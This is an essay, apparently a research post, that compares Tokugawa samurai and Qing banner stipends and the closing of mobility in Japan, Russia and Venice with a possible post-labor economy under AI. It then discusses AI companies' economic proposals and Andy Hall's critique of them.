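Unlike the men who won privileges through the Qing examinations, two much larger groups in East Asia inherited their incomes. The samurai of Tokugawa Japan and the banner people of Qing China descended from soldiers who had fought for their rulers, and the rulers kept paying their families through long periods of peace. Samurai and banner people are a closer model than peasants for people whose labor nobody needs, because their income did not depend on producing anything, while lords lived on what peasants grew.

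### Who received stipends, and how much

Samurai and their families made up 5 or 6 percent of Japan's roughly 30 million people, according to Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished*. Lords paid each household a hereditary stipend measured in koku of rice and added more for men who held office. In the northern domain of Nihonmatsu, the chief finance officer, Abei Matanojō, had a hereditary stipend of 65 koku and received another 35 for his post. Many lower samurai had much less. Lords generally did not let their samurai trade, and samurai in the castle towns could not farm either.

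The Eight Banners were army divisions that the Manchu rulers created before they conquered China in 1644. Each banner had its own flag and included its soldiers' families. In *Manchus and Han*, the historian Edward Rhoads (2000) estimates that by the late nineteenth century the banners had about 300,000 soldiers and five or six million members, a little over 1 percent of China's population. In *A Demographic estimate of the population of the Qing eight banners*, Elliott, Campbell and Lee (2016) stress how small a group this was to hold power for 267 years.

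Only soldiers and officials drew banner pay, and they supported everyone else in the banners. A private in Beijing's light cavalry received 36 taels of silver a year (a tael is about 37 grams) and 22 shi of grain. This was at least twice what the Qing paid soldiers in its ordinary Chinese army. The law barred banner people from trade and all other work except as soldiers, officials or farmers. Those in Beijing needed permission to go more than about 13 miles from the city.

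Both groups were expensive. By the early 1870s, after Japan's central government had taken over the payments from the lords, stipends consumed as much as half of state revenue, according to SamuraiWiki, an online reference work that cites the historian Andrew Gordon. A lower estimate is nearly 30 percent in 1876. The figure for the banners is a rough calculation. If 260,000 regular soldiers averaged 30 taels each, their silver alone came to 7.8 million taels, about a fifth of the roughly 40 million that the Qing government collected in a typical mid-eighteenth-century year.

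### Fixed pay and growing families

The number of banner posts hardly changed while the banner population multiplied. Rhoads cites the genealogy of the Guan, a banner family in southern Manchuria. One generation in the early nineteenth century had 87 males, three of them soldiers. Officials called the rest "idle" bannermen, although many of the Guan presumably farmed.

Rhoads's average is one soldier for every twenty banner people. Divided among twenty people, a cavalryman's grain came to about 110 liters a year each, three fifths of the ration that Qing officials gave adults during the drought of 1743–44. But Rhoads's average includes many families in Manchuria who had land. In three companies from the Beijing area in 1904, roughly half the adult men drew pay, so a typical stipend there fed far fewer than twenty people.

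Samurai families posed less of a problem for their lords, because a stipend belonged to a household and passed to one heir. Younger sons had to find another family to adopt them or live as dependents. Abei Matanojō, for example, was a younger brother adopted into the Abei family. Samurai sold much of their rice to buy everything else, so they lost income whenever rice became cheaper relative to other goods, as it did in the 1720s. Lords who were short of money also "borrowed" part of their samurai's stipends, sometimes as much as half, and seldom paid it back.

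Japan's samurai and China's banner families both lived on credit. The novelist Lao She, whose father was a bannerman and palace guard on three taels a month, recalled that his family paid its debts as soon as the money arrived and then had to borrow again. Rulers sometimes gave debtors relief. In 1789 Matsudaira Sadanobu, the shogun's chief councilor, canceled many of the debts that the shogun's samurai owed to rice brokers. Qing emperors forgave banner families' debts to the treasury and bought back land they had mortgaged, but the families soon fell into debt again.

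The Qing court also tried giving banner families land in place of stipends. Between 1742 and 1758 it settled 3,000 households from Beijing at Lalin in Manchuria, but many soon abandoned their farms and went back to the city. It tried again at nearby Shuangcheng, where the first 53 households arrived in 1824. Chen reports in *State-Sponsored Inequality* that only 698 households from Beijing and another northern garrison moved there over two decades. They received twice as much land as banner families from elsewhere in Manchuria, and civilians who came without permission received none.

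### Office, study and keeping up rank

Holding office was the most respectable way to fill the time. Japanese lords had more samurai than work for them, so they often had several men take turns at one post. The Qing court reserved more than two thirds of 2,277 posts in fourteen central agencies for banner people. Many of those who held these posts were scribes who translated documents into Manchu, a language that fewer and fewer officials could read. Banner candidates could also take a separate translation examination, and about one in fifteen passed at the provincial level.

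Others studied or wrote. Abei Iwane, the finance officer's son, learned Confucian philosophy, military strategy and swordsmanship. In his twenties he copied out all of the *Kojiki* and the *Man'yōshū*, two of the oldest Japanese books. Cao Xueqin, from a family of imperial bondservants in the banners, wrote *Dream of the Red Chamber*, perhaps the most admired Chinese novel, after his family had lost its fortune.

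Men without an office or a vocation found other ways to earn money or pass the time. Katsu Kokichi, a shogunal retainer with a stipend of 41 koku and no post, wrote in his memoirs that he dealt in swords, told fortunes and settled disputes for money in Edo's pleasure quarter. In Qing China, many banner families illegally sold their land to Chinese tenants. A novel by Li Jieren describes the banner quarter of Chengdu at the end of the dynasty, where men strolled under the trees with bird cages and fishing rods while people in the rest of the city hurried to work. The law barred bannermen from opening shops, but Western visitors wrote of their laziness and decay.

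Poor members of both groups still outranked rich commoners in some respects. A samurai wore two swords. A bannerman could stand before a magistrate, while a Han Chinese litigant had to kneel. A convicted bannerman could choose the whip over the heavier bamboo rod. Bannermen usually lived in separate quarters and were not supposed to marry Han women.

Mark Elliott argued in *The Manchu Way* (2001) that the banners kept Manchus a distinct people even as they lost their language and their skill with the bow. People who had not fought for generations still displayed the weapons of their ancestors' profession. Elliott quotes a visitor who saw bows, guns and powder among the furniture in banner homes, and Qiu, in *Power and Identity in the Qing Empire*, found similar objects in lists of property the state confiscated from 94 Manchu and Mongol families. These families were mostly well off, and poorer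 ones may have pawned their weapons.

### How Japan bought out the samurai

The samurai who overthrew the shogun in 1868 abolished the privileges of their own class within a decade. In 1869 they let lords keep a tenth of their former income and told them to cut their samurai's stipends. They allowed samurai to take up farming, trade and industry in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873, which brought commoners into the army.

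That year the government also began to tax stipends. If samurai with stipends under 100 koku gave them up, it offered them six years' worth, half in cash and half in bonds. It extended the offer to larger stipends in 1874. Sakeda and Akita report that 94,656 samurai accepted within three years. In 1876 the government made conversion compulsory and paid entirely in bonds.

Abei Iwane's stipend shows how conversion to bonds could reduce an income. The new government had cut stipends heavily in domains that fought against it, and his was down to 16 koku. Rice averaged 3.45 yen a koku in Nihonmatsu in 1872–74, so the stipend was worth about 55 yen a year. Abei gave it up early. If he had waited until 1876 and received bonds worth twelve years' stipend at 7 percent interest, terms within the range for small stipends, he would have held 662 yen in bonds and earned 46 yen a year.

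In general, bonds worth *m* years' stipend at an interest rate *i* replace a share *mi* of the old income. If prices then rise by a factor *P*, the share falls to

*mi*/*P*.

Abei's bonds were worth 12 years of his stipend and paid 7 percent interest, so the interest replaced 84 percent of his annual stipend. The richest recipients got bonds worth only five to seven and a half years of their income, at 5 percent interest, which replaced 25 to 37.5 percent of it. The price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880, partly because the government printed money to pay for a war against rebel samurai. At double the price, Abei's interest would have bought 42 percent as much rice as his stipend had provided, or less than 7 koku.

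The government had fixed stipends in yen rather than rice in 1875, so they no longer kept their value when the price of rice rose. Prices fell again in the early 1880s, and families who still had their bonds recovered much of the loss. Many had already sold theirs to cover living expenses or to start businesses that failed. An inspector who visited Ishikawa prefecture in 1882 reported that few samurai there had succeeded with their government loans and that most did not work.

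### The revolt of 1877

Several groups of samurai rebelled in the 1870s. The largest revolt began in 1877 in Satsuma, one of the domains that had led the overthrow of the shogun. Its leader, Saigō Takamori, had quit the government after it rejected his plan to invade Korea. Up to about 40,000 men fought on his side, probably fewer than one in ten adult samurai men in Japan. The government's army, mostly conscripts, defeated them in about eight months.

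According to SamuraiWiki, many scholars regard the loss of stipends as a key cause of these revolts. Satsuma complicates this view because many samurai there had received unusually generous bonds, which paid 10 percent interest on ten years' stipend, enough to replace their whole income in yen. But the bonds did not make up for the loss of their swords, their claim to office and their domain's independence. Compensation may have done more to prevent revolt elsewhere, since a samurai with government bonds had reason to want the government to survive. Rebels might not honor its debts.

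Some samurai welcomed the change. Abei wrote to his governor in 1874 to complain that the prefecture was obstructing his request to give up his stipend. He argued that anyone who lives on unearned income, even for a day, takes a day's labor from someone else, and that stipends were weakening the samurai's spirit. He later became vice-president of the lower house of parliament. Sakeda and Akita estimate that only 10 to 20 percent of the samurai in his area were willing to give up their stipends, and few of them are likely to have had his connections and education.

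### How the banner stipends ended

The Qing never carried out a comparable buyout. An edict of 1865 let banner people leave the system and take up other work, but few did. Further reform edicts in 1898 and 1907 also failed, so banner people gained little freedom to earn a living in other ways. The court had run short of money after the Taiping rebellion, so it cut stipends by 30 to 40 percent and replaced its grants for weddings and funerals with loans.

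Revolutionary pamphlets also attacked banner people as idle foreigners who lived off Chinese labor, much as Abei had described the samurai. During the 1911 revolution, fighters in Xi'an killed thousands of people in the Manchu quarter. Elsewhere the change was mostly less violent. The emperor's 1912 abdication agreement promised to continue the stipends until the republic had found banner people another livelihood. The republic paid irregularly, and Rhoads dates the end of the banner system to the mid-1920s. Inflation and unpaid stipends pushed many former soldiers in Beijing into pulling rickshaws.

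The families at Shuangcheng did better because the state had given their ancestors land. A new government could stop paying a stipend much more easily than it could take back thousands of farms. The court allowed private ownership of all the land there in the first years of the twentieth century, and Chen found that the hierarchy of landholding outlived the dynasty. According to Rhoads, Manchus still owned 83 percent of the farmland well after 1911.

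### Why rulers kept paying

Rulers seem to have kept paying stipends as long as they needed the recipients, though not necessarily as soldiers. Japanese lords needed loyal men to collect taxes and run their domains. The Meiji government could do without most samurai once it had conscripts and salaried officials. The Qing court relied on Chinese armies to defeat the Taiping, but it still wanted a group whose fortunes depended entirely on the dynasty. It kept reserving central posts for banner people until its last years.

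Financial strain alone may not explain why Japan abolished its stipends, because the Qing was also desperate for money after the 1850s and cut its payments without abolishing them. Sakeda and Akita doubt that money was the Meiji leaders' only motive and quote the statesman Yamagata Aritomo, who said they had to overturn the social order to get rid of traditional thinking. Two cases cannot settle whether political need explains the difference, especially since it is easy to infer such need after the fact from whom a ruler kept paying. For example, Roman emperors kept up the grain dole for citizens who did little for them, but one could still say the emperors needed those citizens not to riot.

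People in a post-labor order would differ from samurai and banner people in ways that matter for these explanations. Both groups were privileged minorities, and taxpayers had to grow the rice and earn the silver that funded their stipends. If an AI-run economy raised average income to a hundred times subsistence, a government could give everyone five times subsistence for 5 percent of output. Abei's complaint about living on other people's labor would also lose its force, although owners could still object to others living on their capital.

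Other differences are less reassuring. Samurai who lost their stipends could become teachers, policemen or clerks, because Japan needed people in those jobs and only had to lift the ban on other work. In a post-labor order, a family that sold its bonds in a bad year would have no wages to fall back on. Samurai and banner people also had a rank to defend because they could look down on others, and an equal payment to everyone would not provide one.

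### Carvalho's colonial comparison

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) suggests that the closest precedent for an AI catastrophe is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. In a footnote, he mentions the samurai as a "less extreme example" of people whose skills a new technology made worthless. He considers such a catastrophe unlikely but worth preparing for.

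Colonial governments took land and often children, and suppressed rituals, hunting and indigenous political institutions. Young people lost the adults they would have learned from, and addiction and other social problems spread. Many communities could then neither continue their old way of life nor join the new economy.

Carvalho suggests that AI could do something similar without anyone attacking a culture. In his example, an AI program improves from beating half of human programmers to beating 85 percent, which gives students less reason to learn to code. The next group of programmers is therefore weaker, so the same program beats more of them and firms have more reason to use it. Younger students then have fewer skilled people to learn from. Relying on AI for one task could also weaken a person's ability at others, and unemployment could erode habits such as patience and punctuality.

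The stipend groups offer mixed evidence for Carvalho's argument. Qing emperors opened schools to teach Manchu, rewarded people who learned it and tested soldiers every five years. But by the end of the nineteenth century, only about 1 percent of Manchus in Hulan, in the far northeast, could read the language, and at most 0.2 percent could speak it. Official encouragement could not preserve a language that people no longer used with their neighbors. Samurai lost their military function during the long peace but became better educated, because reading and calculation could win them office and respect. The argument therefore depends on whether people would still value skills that AI had made economically useless, as chess players do.

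The colonial comparison also can't isolate the effect of losing work, because Indigenous peoples suffered epidemics, killing, the seizure of their land and the loss of their customs as well. In 1998 the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde compared about 200 First Nations communities in British Columbia. Youth suicide was far rarer in communities with more control over matters such as schools, health services and policing, and those with all six kinds of control they measured had no youth suicides in the five years studied. Healthier communities may have found it easier to gain such control, but the large differences suggest that a shared colonial past did not automatically lead to devastation.

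Members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina have had a hereditary income since 1996, when the tribe began dividing part of its casino profits equally among them. The economist Randall Akee and colleagues (2010) compared children whose families had received the payments for different lengths of time, and also compared them with non-Cherokee neighbors. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21 and reduced the chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22 percent. These results are evidence against the idea that an unearned income by itself ruins people, but they are little guide to a world without jobs, because these children expected to work as adults.

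Samurai and banner people are a better guide to a future in which most people receive a steady income that a government can cut, convert or let inflation erode. Carvalho's precedent is closer to a future in which people also lose control of their schools, customs and land to newcomers who don't need them as people, as in the argument that states will stop needing their populations. He adds that abundance might not protect a stipend, because rich families might have robots make everything they want at home, which would leave few sales or wages to tax. A government could still tax the robots or the land, but only if it had more power than the families who owned them. The Cherokee inherit their payments much as banner families did, but they also elect the council that controls the money.

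## How mobile societies became closed ones

The samurai who lost their stipends in the 1870s belonged to a hereditary class, but some of their ancestors had been farmers who took up arms in a civil war. A post-labor hierarchy would likewise begin with people who had grown up expecting to rise or fall by their own efforts. Long-settled orders are a poor guide to how such people would react. The end of the Chinese examinations suggests that losing a route upward is more dangerous than never having had one. Japan, Russia and Venice each closed routes upward that people had recently used. Venice was a trading city, not an agrarian society, but its closure is the best measured of the three.

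### Japan after a century of war

Rival lords fought over Japan for more than a century from 1467. They needed soldiers, and a farmer who fought well could gain land, followers and sometimes a castle. Many families farmed in peacetime and followed a lord to war, so the line between farmer and warrior was often unclear. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, a farmer's son, rose from servant to general under the warlord Oda Nobunaga. He took Nobunaga's place after 1582 and controlled the whole country by 1590.

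Hideyoshi then closed the route he had used. His officials surveyed the land and registered each field under the farmer who worked it. In 1587 local warriors in Higo province rebelled against a survey. In 1588 Hideyoshi ordered farmers throughout Japan to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. He promised in the edict that the metal would go into a great Buddha in Kyoto, but he also complained that armed farmers withheld taxes and plotted uprisings. In 1591 he banned military men from becoming farmers or townsmen, and farmers from leaving their fields for trade or wage work. Some historians think he only wanted to keep soldiers and rice growers in place for his invasion of Korea, which began in 1592, but the Tokugawa shoguns kept the division between warriors and commoners.

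Lords gained most, because they no longer faced armed villages or ambitious followers with land of their own. Local warriors had to either move to the castle town as samurai on a stipend or give up their rank and keep their land. Many who kept their land became village headmen. Ordinary farmers held their fields more securely and were no longer plundered by armies. They also had reason to fear Hideyoshi, who told his officials in 1590 to kill everyone in any village that resisted the survey. Villages still kept many guns to scare animals away from crops, so the sword hunt did more to make weapons a mark of rank than to remove them.

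Most of the later resistance involved samurai who had lost their masters. Tens of thousands of them defended Osaka castle against the shogunate in 1614–15, and some helped lead the Shimabara rising of 1637–38, in which the shogun's army killed nearly all the rebels. In 1651 the government uncovered a plot by masterless samurai in Edo. It then let dying lords adopt heirs more easily, so that fewer domains lapsed and fewer samurai lost their positions. By about 1710 the new order seemed long established. The *Hagakure*, a collection of sayings from that time by a retired samurai who had never fought in a war, records his wish to be reborn seven times as a retainer of the same house.

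### Russia and the right to leave

Russian peasants had never had much chance of becoming nobles, but they could leave one landlord for another. The law code of 1497 let them leave, for a fee, during the two weeks around St. George's Day in late November, after the harvest. This freedom hurt the tsar's cavalrymen, who lived on small estates and could not equip themselves if their peasants left for a richer landowner.

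War and Ivan IV's terror emptied many villages in the 1570s. In the 1580s the government began to suspend peasants' right to leave in certain "forbidden years", apparently as a temporary measure. A decree of 1597 gave landowners five years to reclaim a runaway, so great landowners hid runaways until the time was up. The cavalrymen repeatedly petitioned for a longer limit, and the government extended it in stages. In June 1648 crowds in Moscow rioted over taxes and corrupt officials. The young tsar Alexis needed the cavalrymen's loyalty and called an assembly, which approved the code of 1649 that abolished the time limit on reclaiming runaways.

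The cavalrymen gained the most from the code. It also helped townsmen by closing the tax-exempt settlements whose residents had undercut their trade, although it tied townsmen to their towns. Peasants gained nothing, and many fled south to the Don River, where the Cossacks, communities of armed frontiersmen, did not send runaways back. In 1670 the Cossack Stepan Razin led an army up the Volga, and peasants along the way killed landlords and officials. The government executed him in 1671. A century later Yemelyan Pugachev, another Don Cossack, claimed to be the murdered tsar Peter III and declared the serfs free. His followers killed well over a thousand nobles before the army defeated them in 1774.

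The tsars had tied peasants to the land to support cavalrymen's service, but by the middle of the seventeenth century infantry with guns was already replacing the cavalry. In 1762 Peter III released nobles from compulsory service but kept the serfs bound. Nobles had come to regard serfdom as an ancient right, while serfs still claimed the land, telling their masters "we are yours, but the land is ours". Russians still say "So much for St. George's Day, Grandma" when a hope comes to nothing, a reference to the time of year when peasants had once been allowed to leave their lords.

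### Venice locks its council

In thirteenth-century Venice, a man without capital could get rich through a contract called the colleganza. An investor at home paid for the goods, and a merchant took them overseas in return for a share of the profit, often a quarter. Successful merchants could enter the Great Council, the parliament that chose the city's officials and restrained its ruler, the doge.

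The economists Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, measured how open the council was by sorting 8,178 members' names from 1261–96 into families. In the first three sessions with surviving lists, 162 families held seats, and 21 of them held half the total. By 1293–96, 47 of the 162 had no seats, and 50 new families held 13 percent. Some of the most prominent families also lost ground, including the Falier, who had produced two doges and fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

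The established families responded with a series of laws known as the Serrata, or closure. Four motions failed between 1286 and 1296 before one passed in February 1297. It let anyone who had sat in the council in the previous four years return with only 12 votes from a committee of 40, which the older families controlled. Outsiders faced a harder test, which later laws tightened. In 1319 the council stopped electing new members. From 1323 a man could sit only if his father and grandfather had.

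Many rich newcomers got in before the door shut. The council grew from about 415 members to about 950. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none in 1293–96, and 76 of those do not appear in any earlier list that survives. Puga and Trefler explain this enlargement with a model of revolt. Let *H* be the share of the population in the council, *L* the share who are poor, and λ the number of outsiders that one council member is worth in a fight. If the council closes its membership, only the middling people who hoped to join will fight, and they make up 1 − *H* − *L*. The council can defeat them if

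*H* ≥ (1 − *L*)/(1 + λ).

If 60 percent of people are poor and λ is 3, the council needs 10 percent of the population on its side. Closing long-distance trade would also hurt the poor, who could otherwise hope to become traveling merchants. Everyone outside the council might then fight, and the council would need 1/(1 + λ) of the population, or 25 percent. The council therefore has to admit more people before it can close trade.

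The laws came in that order. In the 1320s the state took over organizing the galley convoys, which carried the most valuable goods, and let only nobles bid for the ships. A law of 1324 also barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Commoners took part in 51 percent of the surviving colleganza contracts from 1241–61, 27 percent of those from 1310–23, and one of the 34 after that. The contracts of a single notary who worked throughout 1317–42 show a similar fall, from 7 in 44 to 1 in 34, which makes it less likely that the decline only reflects different notaries serving different customers.

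The numbers fit the model less well. The roughly 950 councillors made up perhaps 3 percent of the adult men in a city of around 100,000 people, so each would have had to match more than thirty commoners in a fight. More likely, most commoners never considered fighting, either because they had no leaders or because they had never expected to trade in spices.

Those who did fight came close to winning. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and eleven others forced their way into the council chamber while armed supporters waited outside. The council had the twelve executed that night. In June 1310 a larger rising failed partly because a storm kept two groups of rebels from meeting. Some historians think family feuds, rather than the Serrata, caused that rising. Within a month the council set up the Council of Ten, a secret body that hunted down the rebels and later acquired its own police. When a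 doge from the Falier family tried to overthrow the nobles in 1355, the Ten quickly stopped him.

By 1400 Venetians paid much more attention to rank. The hereditary council lasted until Napoleon's army arrived in 1797, and admirers came to describe its members as selfless servants of the whole city. The richest families also grew wealthier relative to other nobles. In the 1440s and early 1450s, when a man won a galley at auction, his family held on average 56 percent of the galley's shares.

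### War, shared gains and force

Exhaustion after war helps explain only the Japanese case. Farmers there had lived through generations of fighting and could see what they gained from peace. Venice closed its council during a long commercial boom. Russia had suffered a terrible civil war, but it ended 36 years before the code of 1649, which followed riots.

Shared gains seem to matter more, although they went mostly to people who could have led a revolt. Hideyoshi gave local warriors a stipend or secure land, and Venice gave rich newcomers a seat on its Great Council. The French crown did the opposite in 1781 when it limited who could become an officer, and the limits lasted only eight years. The Russian government satisfied the cavalrymen and townsmen, but it had not yet brought the Cossacks under control, and they had weapons, military experience and a frontier to retreat to.

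All three governments used force, and it often worked better after they had won over some of their opponents. In Venice, the last major revolt mentioned here came 58 years after the first law. In Japan, it came 63 years after the sword hunt, if the plot of 1651 counts, and in Russia it came 125 years after the code. Someone who was 15 when the closure began in Venice or Japan would have been in his seventies at the time of the last revolt. Resistance may have faded as people who remembered the open order died, which would fit Gellner's view that barriers between ranks are hard to maintain while people are still moving between them. But the serfs who followed Pugachev revolted even though they had never known anyone who could leave a lord freely.

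These societies did close, so they cannot show how often such attempts fail. After the Black Death, Parliament tried to cap English wages and keep workers with their employers, much as the tsars later tied peasants to the land. But English landlords kept hiring away each other's workers, and serfdom faded. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labor gives landowners a motive to bind peasants, but whether they can depends on the government.

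Japanese and Russian rulers closed their societies partly to keep farmers at work, while the Venetian nobles wanted to keep competitors out. Venice is the closer precedent for a post-labor order, where scarce labor would not be a motive. However, owners of AI might not need to pass any law to keep competitors out, because work would no longer lead to wealth.

People who lost social mobility in a post-labor order would still remember having it. In Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, the economist Tyler Cowen predicts a "massive fight" with people who prepared their children for a different world. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on automation through a strike in 2023, and American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment. Both groups could bargain because employers still needed them.

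### What AI companies have offered

Two AI companies have published ideas for sharing the gains from AI. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) collects nine groups of proposals, mostly from outside economists, and matches them to three scenarios. If AI does little harm to jobs, governments could pay employers around $10,000 a year per trainee. If it causes measurable job losses, they could tax computing or AI output and help displaced workers through a program that might start at about $700 million a year. If the losses are dramatic, they could buy stakes in AI through national wealth funds and tax consumption or business wealth. Divided among 2 percent of the American labor force, or about 3.4 million people, $700 million would be only about $200 each, though the program's designers meant it to grow with the losses.

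OpenAI went further in April 2026 with *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. Its central proposal is a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth from AI. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* also lists a shift of taxes toward capital, affordable access to AI as a right, benefits not tied to an employer, and support that expands automatically when disruption passes a set level. The Decoder mentions trials of a four-day week without a pay cut.

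Most of these measures would give people income, whereas the Venetian council gave its newcomers power and let them pass it on. A citizen with a share in a wealth fund could live well but would have no say over the companies in it unless the share came with votes. But OpenAI also proposes giving workers a formal role in how employers use AI, and letting the public influence how companies design it.

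### Hall's objection

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026), the political economist Andy Hall argued that such a settlement cannot work if the companies causing the disruption design it. They would want to preserve their own position, so the public would treat their plan as one side's opening offer. He compares the companies to enlightened absolutists, the eighteenth-century monarchs who reformed their countries without giving up power.

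Hall gives two more reasons. First, major social contracts in America came out of conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers drew up the New Deal while strikers and populists such as Huey Long threatened something more radical. Second, public demands would quickly outgrow the companies' offers. Some Democrats already want rent control and state-run grocery stores, and Hall expects people who have lost their jobs to AI to demand bans on its use in whole industries.

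His claim that settlements from above fail is too strong if it means they do not last. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance, accident insurance and pensions, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. The programs outlasted him and his empire. They won little loyalty, since the socialist vote rose from about 300,000 in 1881 to 1.4 million in 1890. Experiments with cash payments also give little reason to expect gratitude. Unlike Bismarck's government, a company cannot make its proposals law. But by Beetham's tests, a company's draft settlement could still become legitimate if voters had a real chance to change or reject it.

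Both companies describe their ideas as a starting point for debate, and Anthropic says they are not necessarily its own positions. Critics doubt OpenAI's sincerity. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quotes the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who called OpenAI's April paper "cover for regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought it better than the company's earlier ones, but pointed out that a political group whose largest donor is OpenAI's president was campaigning against a candidate who had sponsored an AI safety law. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* takes the proposals seriously, partly because public institutions had produced nothing as comprehensive.

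### Why prepare before the backlash

Hall wants researchers to draft and test good ideas years before a crisis, because politicians in a crisis use whatever ideas are at hand. He also wants the companies to publish data on how AI affects work, and to make commitments that take effect only if unemployment reaches a certain level. Affected people would then have good information and could negotiate the larger settlement themselves.

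Some measures work only if they start early. In an economic policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes investment accounts for every American, starting while unemployment is still around 5 percent. At a return of 7 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,870 in twenty years but only $1,970 in ten. The framework holds back longer unemployment benefits and limits on the pace of job losses until unemployment reaches around 10 percent. It discusses a universal basic income only for unemployment above historical peaks and does not yet endorse one.

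Venice's history suggests a more political reason to act early. The rebels of 1310 nearly succeeded, but by 1355 the Council of Ten had had decades to build up its police. Automated policing could likewise make resistance harder the longer people wait. Hall's plan postpones the main negotiation until after the damage begins, so it depends on people's votes still counting then.

### What has happened since May

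Hall also distinguishes anxiety about AI from a backlash, by which he means "concrete demands for tangible, punitive policies". He expects a backlash to begin once unemployment has risen by at least two percentage points and people blame AI. He admits the threshold is arbitrary, but bases it on estimates that each extra point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about one percentage point, so a two-point rise could decide a close election. Those estimates come mostly from periods when jobs and output fell together, and voters might react differently to losing jobs in a boom.

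Unemployment has not come close to his threshold. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the rate fell by a tenth of a point even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. If all those people counted as unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6 percent, still far short of a two-point rise.

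Some voters demanded restrictions anyway. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in the November elections. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win Congress, and that well-funded groups supporting the AI industry struggled to win races. Yet in one poll Mills cites, only 1 percent of voters named AI as the reason for their vote. Hall had already noted the argument that people oppose data centers mainly because they do not want large buildings nearby. The local votes show that people will support punitive measures before they lose jobs, but Hall's forecast of a national backlash after a two-point rise remains untested.

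The companies have moved partly in the direction he recommended, though not necessarily because of him. Anthropic announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy the same day it released its June framework, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects, worth $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in computing credits, and said that technology companies should not make these choices alone.

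November's figures also show a problem with automatic triggers. A benefit tied only to the unemployment rate would have become slightly harder to trigger that month, even though jobs disappeared. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch wages and labor force participation as well. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* favors expanding unemployment programs now for everyone who loses a job, which would spare workers from having to prove AI was the cause.
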